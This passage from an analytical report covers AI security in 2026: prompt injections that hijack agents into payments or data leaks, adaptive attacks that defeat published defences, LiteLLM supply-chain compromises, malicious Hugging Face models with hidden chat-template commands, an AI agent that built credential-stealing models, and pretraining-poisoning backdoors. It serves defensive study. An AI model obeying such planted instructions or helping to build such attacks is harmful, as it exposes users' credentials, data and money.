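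They also tested whether such text works by asking 13 models to summarise web pages, in 5,200 trials overall. Smaller models followed the planted instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google ran its own scan of Common Crawl, leaving social media for a separate study, and had the same difficulty with teaching material. SecurityWeek reports that the genuine injections included pranks, attempts to turn AI agents away, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Without the underlying count, that could mean a few dozen more cases or several thousand. Neither Google nor the security company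 Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling.

These surveys provide a good deal of evidence about opportunists but almost none about spies, because researchers can find only what they search for. Khodayari and colleagues looked for known phrases, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases. Their results would not include an attacker who used new wording, or one who sent a private email to a single company, as an EchoLeak attacker would have done.

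### Payments and a cloud provider's questions

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two campaigns clearly aimed at making money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would find them. One site imitated the documentation of a software library. It contained text, hidden from human visitors, instructing coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the payment went to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative site.

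Zscaler tested the payment scam on its own agent with 26 different models, and four of them paid. This doesn't mean 15% of real agents would pay, because people use some models far more than others and many agents can't make payments. The fake DeBank site fooled two models, but only when they had no trusted reference to the real one.

At $3 a time, the scam needs many victims, but the attacker doesn't have to choose them or write to them. The small sum may also help the attacker, because a user who lets an agent spend money is more likely to exempt $3 from approval than $300. This attacker would be near the bottom of NIST's targeting scale. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack on AI agents. Such tools would reduce the skill an attacker needs.

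In early December 2026 a developer reported that ordinary queries to Alibaba Cloud through its official command-line tool had returned errors containing instructions for the AI agent running the tool. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the information the agent was told to send back, including the user's login name and email address, the location of the project's code, the agent's model and tools, its current task and the instructions it was working under.

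Alibaba Cloud said that frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, meant to tell suspicious traffic from normal use. It said it would use any details only for security, and promised to stop sending such prompts. The explanation doesn't fully fit the developer's tests, in which a single request got the same response, although his earlier heavy use might have had a lasting effect. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The developer sent nothing back, and there is no public sign that any agent did.

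Alibaba said it was protecting a commercial service from abuse. The information would also have helped a company learn how customers use rival AI agents, though there is no evidence that Alibaba wanted it for that. A threat model that listed only criminals and spies would have missed this case, as would one that treated replies from a paid supplier as trusted. The developer checked that the responses came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain. This is good evidence of where the text came from, but it doesn't show whether an agent should obey it.

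### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Developers have published many defences against prompt injection, often reporting that almost no attacks succeed. In *static* testing, the researcher runs a fixed set of known attacks and counts how many succeed. In *adaptive* testing, an attacker keeps adapting the attack until it works or the budget runs out.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its developer's rules). Some defences relied on carefully worded instructions to the model, some on extra training, and others on a separate detector or a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The team attacked each one with automated methods that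 used feedback to improve, and also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the majority had rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two defences let through as few as 1% of attacks in a static test but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For another, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The four detectors did little better, and even the most resistant failed 71% of the time. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in every case at least one human participant succeeded.

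The gap, like the error in the two-target example, arises because a static success rate is an average over a list of attacks. If a defence stops 99 of 100 known attacks, the static success rate is 1%, but an attacker who discovers which attack still works will use only that one and succeed every time. Attackers can also write new attacks. Developers often build defences with the same published attacks in mind, so a defence may stop those examples and little else.

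Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat it. Their results are therefore close to a worst case. They accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and a company worried about copied templates from the web might still benefit from a detector that stops them. The static figure is a fair guide to those attackers until they adapt, but a very poor guide to someone who has a month to get one particular company's files.

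### How well the 2026 models resist

Developers now publish more detailed results, and models have improved quickly. Most of the figures below are Anthropic's own. They come from VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, from VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* for Opus 4.8 in a browser, and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* for the rest. "Safeguards" means extra protection Anthropic adds around the model.

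| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with |
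| Opus 4.8 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Same Gray Swan test | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The same model can be almost immune in one setting and easy to hijack in another, so a single number for "Opus 4.6" would be useless to a buyer. The number of attempts matters just as much. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, the attacker's overall success rate would pass 78.6% after eight attempts. In the test, reaching that rate took up to 200 attempts, which suggests that some scenarios were hijacked almost at once and others hardly ever. When an attacker can send unlimited emails, the figure for 200 attempts is the relevant one for both attacker and defender.

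The zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but 129 scenarios are not very many. Even if real attackers chose at random from the same kind of scenario, which they don't, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Anthropic has tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker who combines several known techniques, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes the 1% success rate in one such test as a meaningful risk. Testing against an adaptive attacker is much better than using a fixed list of scenarios, though it may miss techniques that nobody has published.

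Later Claude models continued the trend. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included. It also warned that in some circumstances Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

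OpenAI's published tests have been narrower. The April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 described a static test that covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks seldom succeeded directly through the chat but succeeded more often through tools and through outside content, the route an attacker like the one in the EchoLeak scenario would use.

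### Limiting what an attacker can gain

If a model might obey a stranger, the safest course is to limit what obeying can achieve. David C recommends ordinary software rules that restrict what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. He cites a principle from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes text from that person. A stranger who sends an email can't open the company's files, so an assistant shouldn't be able to open them while it reads that email.

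Applied strictly, this would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also have removed much of the reason to buy Copilot, since people want an assistant that can read a customer's email and check it against internal documents. Microsoft has developed a less drastic approach called FIDES, which PYMNTS describes as blocking indirect injection with fixed rules that control the flow of information. A rule might let the assistant combine the email and the documents but stop it from sending the result outside the company.

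Fixed rules have an advantage against attackers who adapt. An attacker who keeps rewording an email may eventually get the model to follow its instructions, but rewording can't change a rule that the model doesn't control. The attacker would have to find a mistake in the rule or in the software that enforces it, which is a familiar security problem that engineers know how to fix.

Separating untrusted text from instructions helps less, for the reasons already given. Microsoft also uses spotlighting, which marks parts of the text so that the model can tell them apart, but this defence failed more than 95% of the time in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. David C still recommends marking outside text because it makes attacks harder. He warns against filters that look for known phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack, and against any product advertised as able to "stop" prompt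 injection.

A developer can also require the user's approval before the agent does anything risky. Requiring it for every payment, however small, would defeat the $3 scam. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Manifold Security showed that another extension in the same browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default, but as critical if the user had told Claude to act without asking. But approval depends on people reading the requests, and someone who sees fifty a day will probably stop reading them.

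Finally, David C recommends keeping detailed logs, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed attempts may reveal them. Logging works best when the attacker has to practise on the victim's own system. An attacker may be able to practise elsewhere if anyone can buy the product, and the victim will then see only the finished email.

The NCSC's pessimism is compatible with the low success rates of attacks on the newest models. David C argues that a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, but a model without that boundary can still resist nearly every attack. OpenAI, too, acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Whether resisting nearly every attack is good enough depends on what a single success would give the attacker. It probably is for an agent with $3 to spend, but one success in a thousand may be too many for an assistant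 that can read all of a company's email. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C advises that it may not be a good use for a language model. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which attackers exploited for about a decade before safer defaults made it rare.

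## Compromised packages and model files: LiteLLM and Hugging Face

A prompt injection works only if the model follows it. Tampering with the software around the model doesn't depend on the model's response, because a computer runs whatever program its owner installs. AI developers install a lot of software written by strangers. Much of it comes from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and many of their models come from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Attackers used both sites in 2026.

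### What LiteLLM does

LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets developers use more than 100 language models through a single interface. Without it, they would have to work with each provider's own interface and access keys. Companies often run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that all their requests to AI models pass through. Employees then don't need their own keys, and the company can track its spending in one place.

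The gateway therefore has to hold the company's keys for every provider. A thief who gets them can run expensive models on the company's account and may also be able to read its data. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, points out that whoever compromises this one package can reach every AI credential in an organisation. The server often also holds cloud keys and database passwords.

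### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a configuration mistake in late February and stole a powerful access token for Trivy's account on GitHub, where developers store and build their code. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, so the intruder may have seen some of the new ones.

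A group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code, so developers who asked for a version they had used for months received that code instead.

LiteLLM's developers ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check when they built their software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three mistakes that let attackers get in through this check. The build fetched Trivy without specifying a version, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment permanently held the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although scanning didn't require them.

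At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7, followed 13 minutes later by version 1.82.8. Both collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), by the security company Datadog, explains that the first version did this only when a program used the affected part of LiteLLM. The second did it whenever Python started, even if nothing on the machine used LiteLLM.

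Accounts differ on whether LiteLLM's own build system published the bad versions or the attackers uploaded them directly. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and PyPI's account of a stolen token both support a direct upload. LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, so a customer who reviewed it carefully would have found nothing wrong.

Many victims had probably never heard of Trivy, and some had never chosen to install LiteLLM. A company could get LiteLLM by installing a tool for building AI agents. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 other PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have allowed the malicious versions.

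### What TeamPCP wanted

SOCRadar describes TeamPCP as financially motivated. A broker with ties to a ransomware programme later advertised more than 150 GB of the campaign's stolen data on Telegram. Some of the stolen credentials also allowed the group to publish other people's software. Datadog traces the campaign from Trivy to dozens of JavaScript packages, then to tools from the security company Checkmarx, then LiteLLM, and on 27 March to Telnyx, a package for telephone services.

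Some of the group's actions made no money. On 22 March, its servers distributed a script that wiped machines configured for Iran and installed a backdoor on others. The same day, the attackers renamed 44 of Aqua's internal repositories to announce that TeamPCP owned the company, which a spy hoping to keep access would have been unlikely to do.

The Mozilla.ai article suggests that the attackers picked LiteLLM because of the keys it holds. Trend Micro thinks that the campaign didn't specifically target AI and that LiteLLM was a valuable but incidental victim. The order of events supports Trend Micro's view, since the group seems to have gone wherever its latest stolen credentials led. The group would rank low on NIST's targeting scale, despite its considerable skill.

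LiteLLM's developers would have done better to ask which outside programs could read their publishing passwords than to ask who might want to attack them, because they could easily have overlooked a group with no special interest in AI. An assessor who thought only about accidents would have counted the scanner as a safeguard and might have recommended running it more often.

### Hours of exposure and numbers of downloads

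The public figures for the March attack differ by a factor of more than two.

| Source | Time available on PyPI | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The longer figure in PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is probably right, since PyPI runs the index and other evidence supports it. An investigation log published by FutureSearch, whose engineers found the malware, shows them downloading an infected copy from PyPI at 11:58. If the log uses UTC, that was 79 minutes after the first upload, which is also when PyPI says it received its first report. The package therefore can't have been gone after 40 or 46 minutes.

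One automated system may download the same package many times a day, so each download can't be counted as a separate victim. PyPI's number is more useful as a measure of installation habits. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, LiteLLM would have been installed about 258,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes. The compromised versions account for 46% of that. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

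The attack came to light because a bug in the malware started so many processes that infected machines ran out of memory. At first it looked like an accident to FutureSearch's engineers, who suspected that an AI coding agent had got stuck in a loop. They published a warning 72 minutes after the first symptom. If the attackers had tested the malware better, it might have stayed on PyPI much longer.

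### Exposure and confirmed loss

In August the security company CloudSEK described a dataset built from about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) gives a total of more than 2,500 in its text, and stresses that neither this nor the headline figure is a count of victims. CPO Magazine quotes CloudSEK's warning that the figures describe "reconstructed exposure" and don't prove that every listed organisation was compromised.

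SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the organisation records and found that 2,085 (95%) showed data captured before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The other 103 first appear on 24 March or later. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built their malicious version of Trivy. Most of these organisations were therefore exposed through Trivy, and headlines that blame LiteLLM for all of them are wrong, although some of the 2,085 may have installed the malicious LiteLLM as well.

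Organisations in the dataset differ in how certain the match is and how much they lost. SOCRadar rates 56% of the matches as high confidence. Volkswagen is one of these, with 2,242 runs of automated build jobs but no passwords or keys in the captured sample. Other organisations lost hundreds of keys. Revoking a stolen key before anyone uses it prevents further damage, but the dataset doesn't show which owners did so.

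Far fewer organisations are publicly known to have suffered actual losses. The EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, assessed with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy stage to get into a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 91.7 GB of compressed data. Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM compromise. A supplier like Mercor may know a lot about how rival AI companies train their models, and a competitor or a state might pay more for that information than criminals would for access keys.

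The number of confirmed cases is a lower limit on how many organisations were harmed, and the 2,500 is closer to an upper limit for the organisations in this dataset. The true number could be almost anywhere in between.

### The October compromise

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system. It ran security scans in isolation, moved releases to a separate repository and, as it announced, stopped using long-lived passwords to publish on PyPI. On 21 October 2026, the new system published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

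*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attacker's entry to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally put a master key in a public repository. The key gave access to an experimental platform for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform's agents needed access to GitHub to propose code changes, and someone had given them a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker could use this token to change any of the company's repositories, and did use it to steal two engineers' tokens and other credentials. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) supports this timeline with evidence from outside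 the company.

Normally, an engineer had to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, had to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to send out bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could publish a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

LiteLLM first said that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The company later warned that parts of its early account were wrong, and Wang's version shows that the controls weren't independent. Suppose each of two engineers has a 5% chance of having a token stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that both tokens are stolen is 0.25%. But if the attacker can use one token to get the other, as with the owner's token here, they need to steal only that one, and the chance is about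 5%. Wang adds that the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch off the approval rule, but he thinks they used several accounts to attract less attention.

Wang reports that on LiteLLM's other internal systems, the attacker searched mainly for tokens that give access to AI models. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) says the malware also looked for login files of AI development tools and for the keys and model settings stored in LiteLLM gateways. This malware started the same way as the March malware, but that is only weak evidence that TeamPCP was responsible, since security companies had published the technique seven months earlier. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

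The bad version stayed on PyPI for about 1 hour 43 minutes. It also went into LiteLLM's official Docker images (ready-made copies of the gateway), which had been the safe option in March. Removing the images took nearly an hour longer because staff had to wake the people with access.

Both attacks began with a credential that its owner knew was compromised and had tried to deal with. Removing the file might have been enough to keep an accident from having any further effect, but an attacker may already have a copy and can use it months later. Asking in May who could have read the file before it was removed would not have required much foresight.

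### How a downloaded model can carry an attack

A model consists mostly of numbers, which can't steal a password by themselves. But a model on Hugging Face usually comes with other material, some of which can run as code or contain instructions.

Loading a model from a stranger can be much like running a stranger's program. Some older file formats can store code along with the weights, and a computer may run that code as it opens the file. A model with an unusual design may also come with its own program files, which the user has to allow to run.

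A less obvious risk is the chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads, with markers for who said what. A malicious template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. The model might then tell the user to run a harmful command, or run one itself if it works as an agent with access to the computer. This is also prompt injection, but the attacker's text comes with the model instead of in an email.

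An attacker can also hide a malicious program in the model file and use the template to get the user to run it. A model may also have learned unwanted behaviour from planted training data, which scanning its files for hostile code would not reveal.

### Five malicious models in 3.27 million

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. GGUF is a popular file format for running models on a personal computer. He found five malicious models from two actors, with 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. The word "victims" in the title is an overstatement. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün says, and many of those who downloaded a model may never have run it or followed its instructions.

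The larger campaign, Mir2k, offered two "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests. Each file contained a hidden program for controlling a Windows computer remotely. The templates were harmless at first, but days later the attacker changed them so that the models asked users to run a command that would start the program. The second actor's models behaved normally until a user typed a certain phrase. The template then secretly told any agent with access to the computer to download and run a script.

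Five malicious repositories in 3,273,389 is about one in 655,000. Someone who picked ten repositories at random would have about one chance in 65,000 of including a malicious one. This isn't anyone's actual risk, because people don't choose repositories at random.

Attackers choose to distribute models that people will want, such as uncensored models, which the big companies don't usually offer. People who look for such models face a much higher risk than the average suggests, while a company that uses only official models from well-known developers probably faces a lower one.

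Downloads are also spread very unevenly across models. Suppose a site has a million models, one of them malicious, and users make ten million downloads a month. If the malicious model accounts for 5,000 of those, one download in 2,000 is malicious, which is 500 times the rate per repository. For Hugging Face, we would need to divide the 2,428 downloads by all downloads over the same period. The result would still be an average over users with very different habits.

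Finally, like the searches for prompt injections on the web, the scan could find only what it looked for. Security companies had already warned about malicious templates (Pillar Security demonstrated them in July 2025), but the scan might have missed an attack hidden somewhere new. The results also depend on when the scan was run. A few days earlier, before the attacker changed the Mir2k models, a scan that checked only the templates would have missed them.

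A discovery two days before Düzgün's scan illustrates the problem of timing. On 24 November, the security company JFrog found a set of repositories, which Hugging Face disabled the same day. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the case. JFrog has high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, built and published the models. The first posed as a version of Meta's Llama but contained a program for stealing credentials. Fourteen seconds after uploading it, the agent tested it on its own machine and leaked its access key and database password.

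Five hours later the same account published a second model, which contained no weights and triggered no warning on Hugging Face. It seemed to target one particular system for running models, so the operator may have had a specific victim in mind. There were 13 repositories in all, many of them apparently tests, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

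Adding those 13 repositories to Düzgün's five would raise the rate to 5.5 per million but hardly change the danger to most users. The effort required of the attacker is more informative. These people needed only an ordinary account and didn't have to break into Hugging Face, as an intruder did in July 2026. With an agent to write and upload the models, an attacker whose repositories are disabled can try again the same afternoon.

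### Which defences would have broken the chain

The table compares five common defences with the attacks they would have faced.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Malicious models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Keeps the bad Trivy out of LiteLLM, and the bad LiteLLM away from users | Protects users who stay on an older version | Blocks later changes, but not a model that was malicious from the start |
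| Waiting three days before installing | Protects users | Protects users | Helps only if someone finds the problem in time |
| Short-lived credentials | Leave the scanner little to steal | Would have made the key leaked in May useless by October | No effect |
| Signatures | Can reveal an upload from outside the usual process | No effect | Show who published a model, not whether it is safe |
| Safer file formats | No effect | No effect | Stop code hidden in the weights, but not a malicious template |

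Pinning a version means telling the installer to fetch exactly that version. Pinning is the only defence in the table that could have stopped the March attack at two points. But a version number isn't always enough, because an attacker can move the label to different code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's version labels. PyPI recommends also recording a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so that the installer rejects a file that has changed.

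The drawback of staying on an old version is that its flaws remain. In March, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had confirmed a safe newer one. According to LiteLLM's later security notices, 1.82.6 had a serious SQL injection flaw, which the developers fixed only in version 1.83.7. Users who followed the advice and then forgot to upgrade would have avoided the March attack but remained exposed to anyone exploiting the SQL injection flaw.

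A waiting period before installing new releases is a compromise. PyPI gives the example of refusing any package less than three days old, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. Both bad versions of LiteLLM were gone within three hours, so a three-day wait would have protected everyone who used one. The wait works partly because other people install new releases immediately. In March, a company raised the alarm after it installed the new version and its machines crashed. If everybody waited three days, detection would depend on researchers who examine new packages, and attackers could respond by keeping their malware hidden for longer, as Mir2k did.

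Short-lived credentials address theft more directly. PyPI's Trusted Publishing system gives a project's build system a token that soon expires, so a stolen copy is useless by the next day. LiteLLM adopted this after March, but the attacker in October didn't need a publishing password, because the stolen GitHub tokens could operate the release system itself. The company had replaced the credentials stolen in the first attack but left other long-lived ones in place. The change in method fits NIST's idea of threat shifting, whether or not it was the same attacker.

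Signatures have a similar limit, because they show only that a release came through the official process. The March versions apparently didn't, so users who required proof of origin could have rejected them. The malicious October version had a genuine signature because, as LiteLLM acknowledged, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" it. LiteLLM has since stopped storing a signing key that someone could steal, but this wouldn't have helped in October, because the attacker controlled the signing process.

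The October attack would have been harder if the company had kept the rule about the physical device, because a stolen token doesn't let an intruder copy a device in an office. But an intruder with the owner's token could have removed the rule. It would have been more effective to give the experimental platform a token that could only propose changes to a few repositories, because the intruder who got in on 10 October would then have found little worth taking.

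The safest common format for models is safetensors, which holds only the weights and a basic description. According to Düzgün, software that loads safetensors files rejects any with extra data at the end, so the format would also have blocked Mir2k's method of hiding a program. Refusing to run program files that come with a model would have stopped JFrog's second example. Neither measure deals with the chat template, because models in every common format can have one. Someone who downloads a model from an unknown publisher should read or replace its template, and shouldn't let the model run commands on a machine that holds anything valuable.

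## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

A safe file format keeps hostile code out of a downloaded model, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. Much of the training text comes from the public web, so a poisoner can publish something and hope that a developer collects it. In October 2025 researchers reported that, for at least one simple kind of attack, the size of a training set offers much less protection than it had seemed to. A few bad pages among billions had seemed too few to affect a model.

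### A share of the data or a fixed number

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so if an attack needs a fixed percentage, each new generation of models is harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data or only a fixed number of documents. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI.

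The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They normally used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The researchers also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

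The planted behaviour was harmless. A model was supposed to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it right after the first stage of training, before the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

To measure success, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means each token is about as hard to guess as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse by then.

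With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Anthropic's published charts show that the two largest models began to respond after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents and the smallest after about 150 to 250, so the larger models, if anything, needed fewer. The team tried only three amounts, so it can't say that the required number is exactly constant, but the number clearly doesn't grow twentyfold.

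Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two further tests. In one, they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a phrase made it switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training in which a model learns how to respond to users. Here the phrase made the model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly reduced the attack's success. They attribute the pattern to larger models learning from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned data.

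### What a fixed number does to the attacker's costs

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The table shows how many documents an attacker would need if every model required the same percentage as the smallest. The last row illustrates a case far beyond anything the team tested.

| Training text | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% | Documents needed at a fixed number |
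|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600M model) | 250 | 250 |
| 40 billion (2B model) | 830 | 250 |
| 140 billion (7B model) | 2,900 | 250 |
| 260 billion (13B model) | 5,400 | 250 |
| 10 trillion (illustration) | 208,000 | 250, if the pattern holds |

If the number is fixed, poisoning a larger model takes no more work and tends to affect more users. A developer who collects more of the web also gives the attacker more places to publish. But writing the documents was already easy, and Anthropic points out that attackers were limited mainly by whether they could get their text into a training set at all. The fixed number probably helps them most by making the poison harder to notice, because 250 strange documents attract less attention than 208,000.

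The result also shows how an assessor who thinks only about accidents can go wrong. The damage from ordinary bad data grows with its share of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and found that a model's general quality fell as a power of the corrupted share. An assessor worried about quality is therefore right to monitor percentages, and would dismiss 0.00016% as negligible. But an attacker who plants a response to one rare phrase doesn't have to outweigh the rest of the data, because the phrase hardly ever appears there.

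The number of poisoned examples doesn't fully determine whether poisoning works either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which a planted behaviour disappeared when the poisoned examples fell from 500 to 400 among 100,000 clean ones. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the behaviour persisted even when the clean data grew to 400,000, and in some settings adding clean data made the poison more effective. The 250-document figure is therefore a result for one behaviour and one way of training, not a general threshold.

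### From gibberish to a useful attack

Few attackers would gain much from making a model talk nonsense. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that so few documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and stealing data is more complicated to learn than producing nonsense. The fine-tuning experiments in *PoisonForge* (2026) provide some evidence that complexity matters, because attacks succeeded less often when the attacker wanted longer output.

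Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their planted behaviour would survive realistic safety training. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching behaviour.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a harmful behaviour would survive a full course of later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker, and it survived when 0.1% of the original text was poisoned. Given 32 tries at each test task, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 92.7% of tasks with one kind of trigger and in 10.5% with another. The smallest agent did so in 13.1% and 2.1%. Standard capability tests did not reveal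 the backdoor.

This result is worrying, but 0.1% of that training text was roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, still ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the rate fell to 1.4% of tasks, which would make the attack very unreliable. That figure comes from a single training run with the less effective trigger, so it may understate what 2,500 documents can do.

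Poisoning meant to change a model's opinions seems to work differently. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction training, the difference fell to 2.6 points. More of the effect survived in their smallest model, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for hidden commands. Opinions probably respond differently because later training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which can change a general preference but never affect a rare trigger.

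### Getting text into a training set

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get it there from outside. The classic study of that step is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), who examined ten collections of images, several with hundreds of millions of entries. To save space and avoid copyright trouble, the publishers distributed lists of web addresses instead of the pictures. Some addresses had since lapsed, and whoever bought them could change what later users downloaded. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of either of two popular collections. That is about 40,000 pictures in the smaller one, and in their own test 1,000 were enough to make a model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time.

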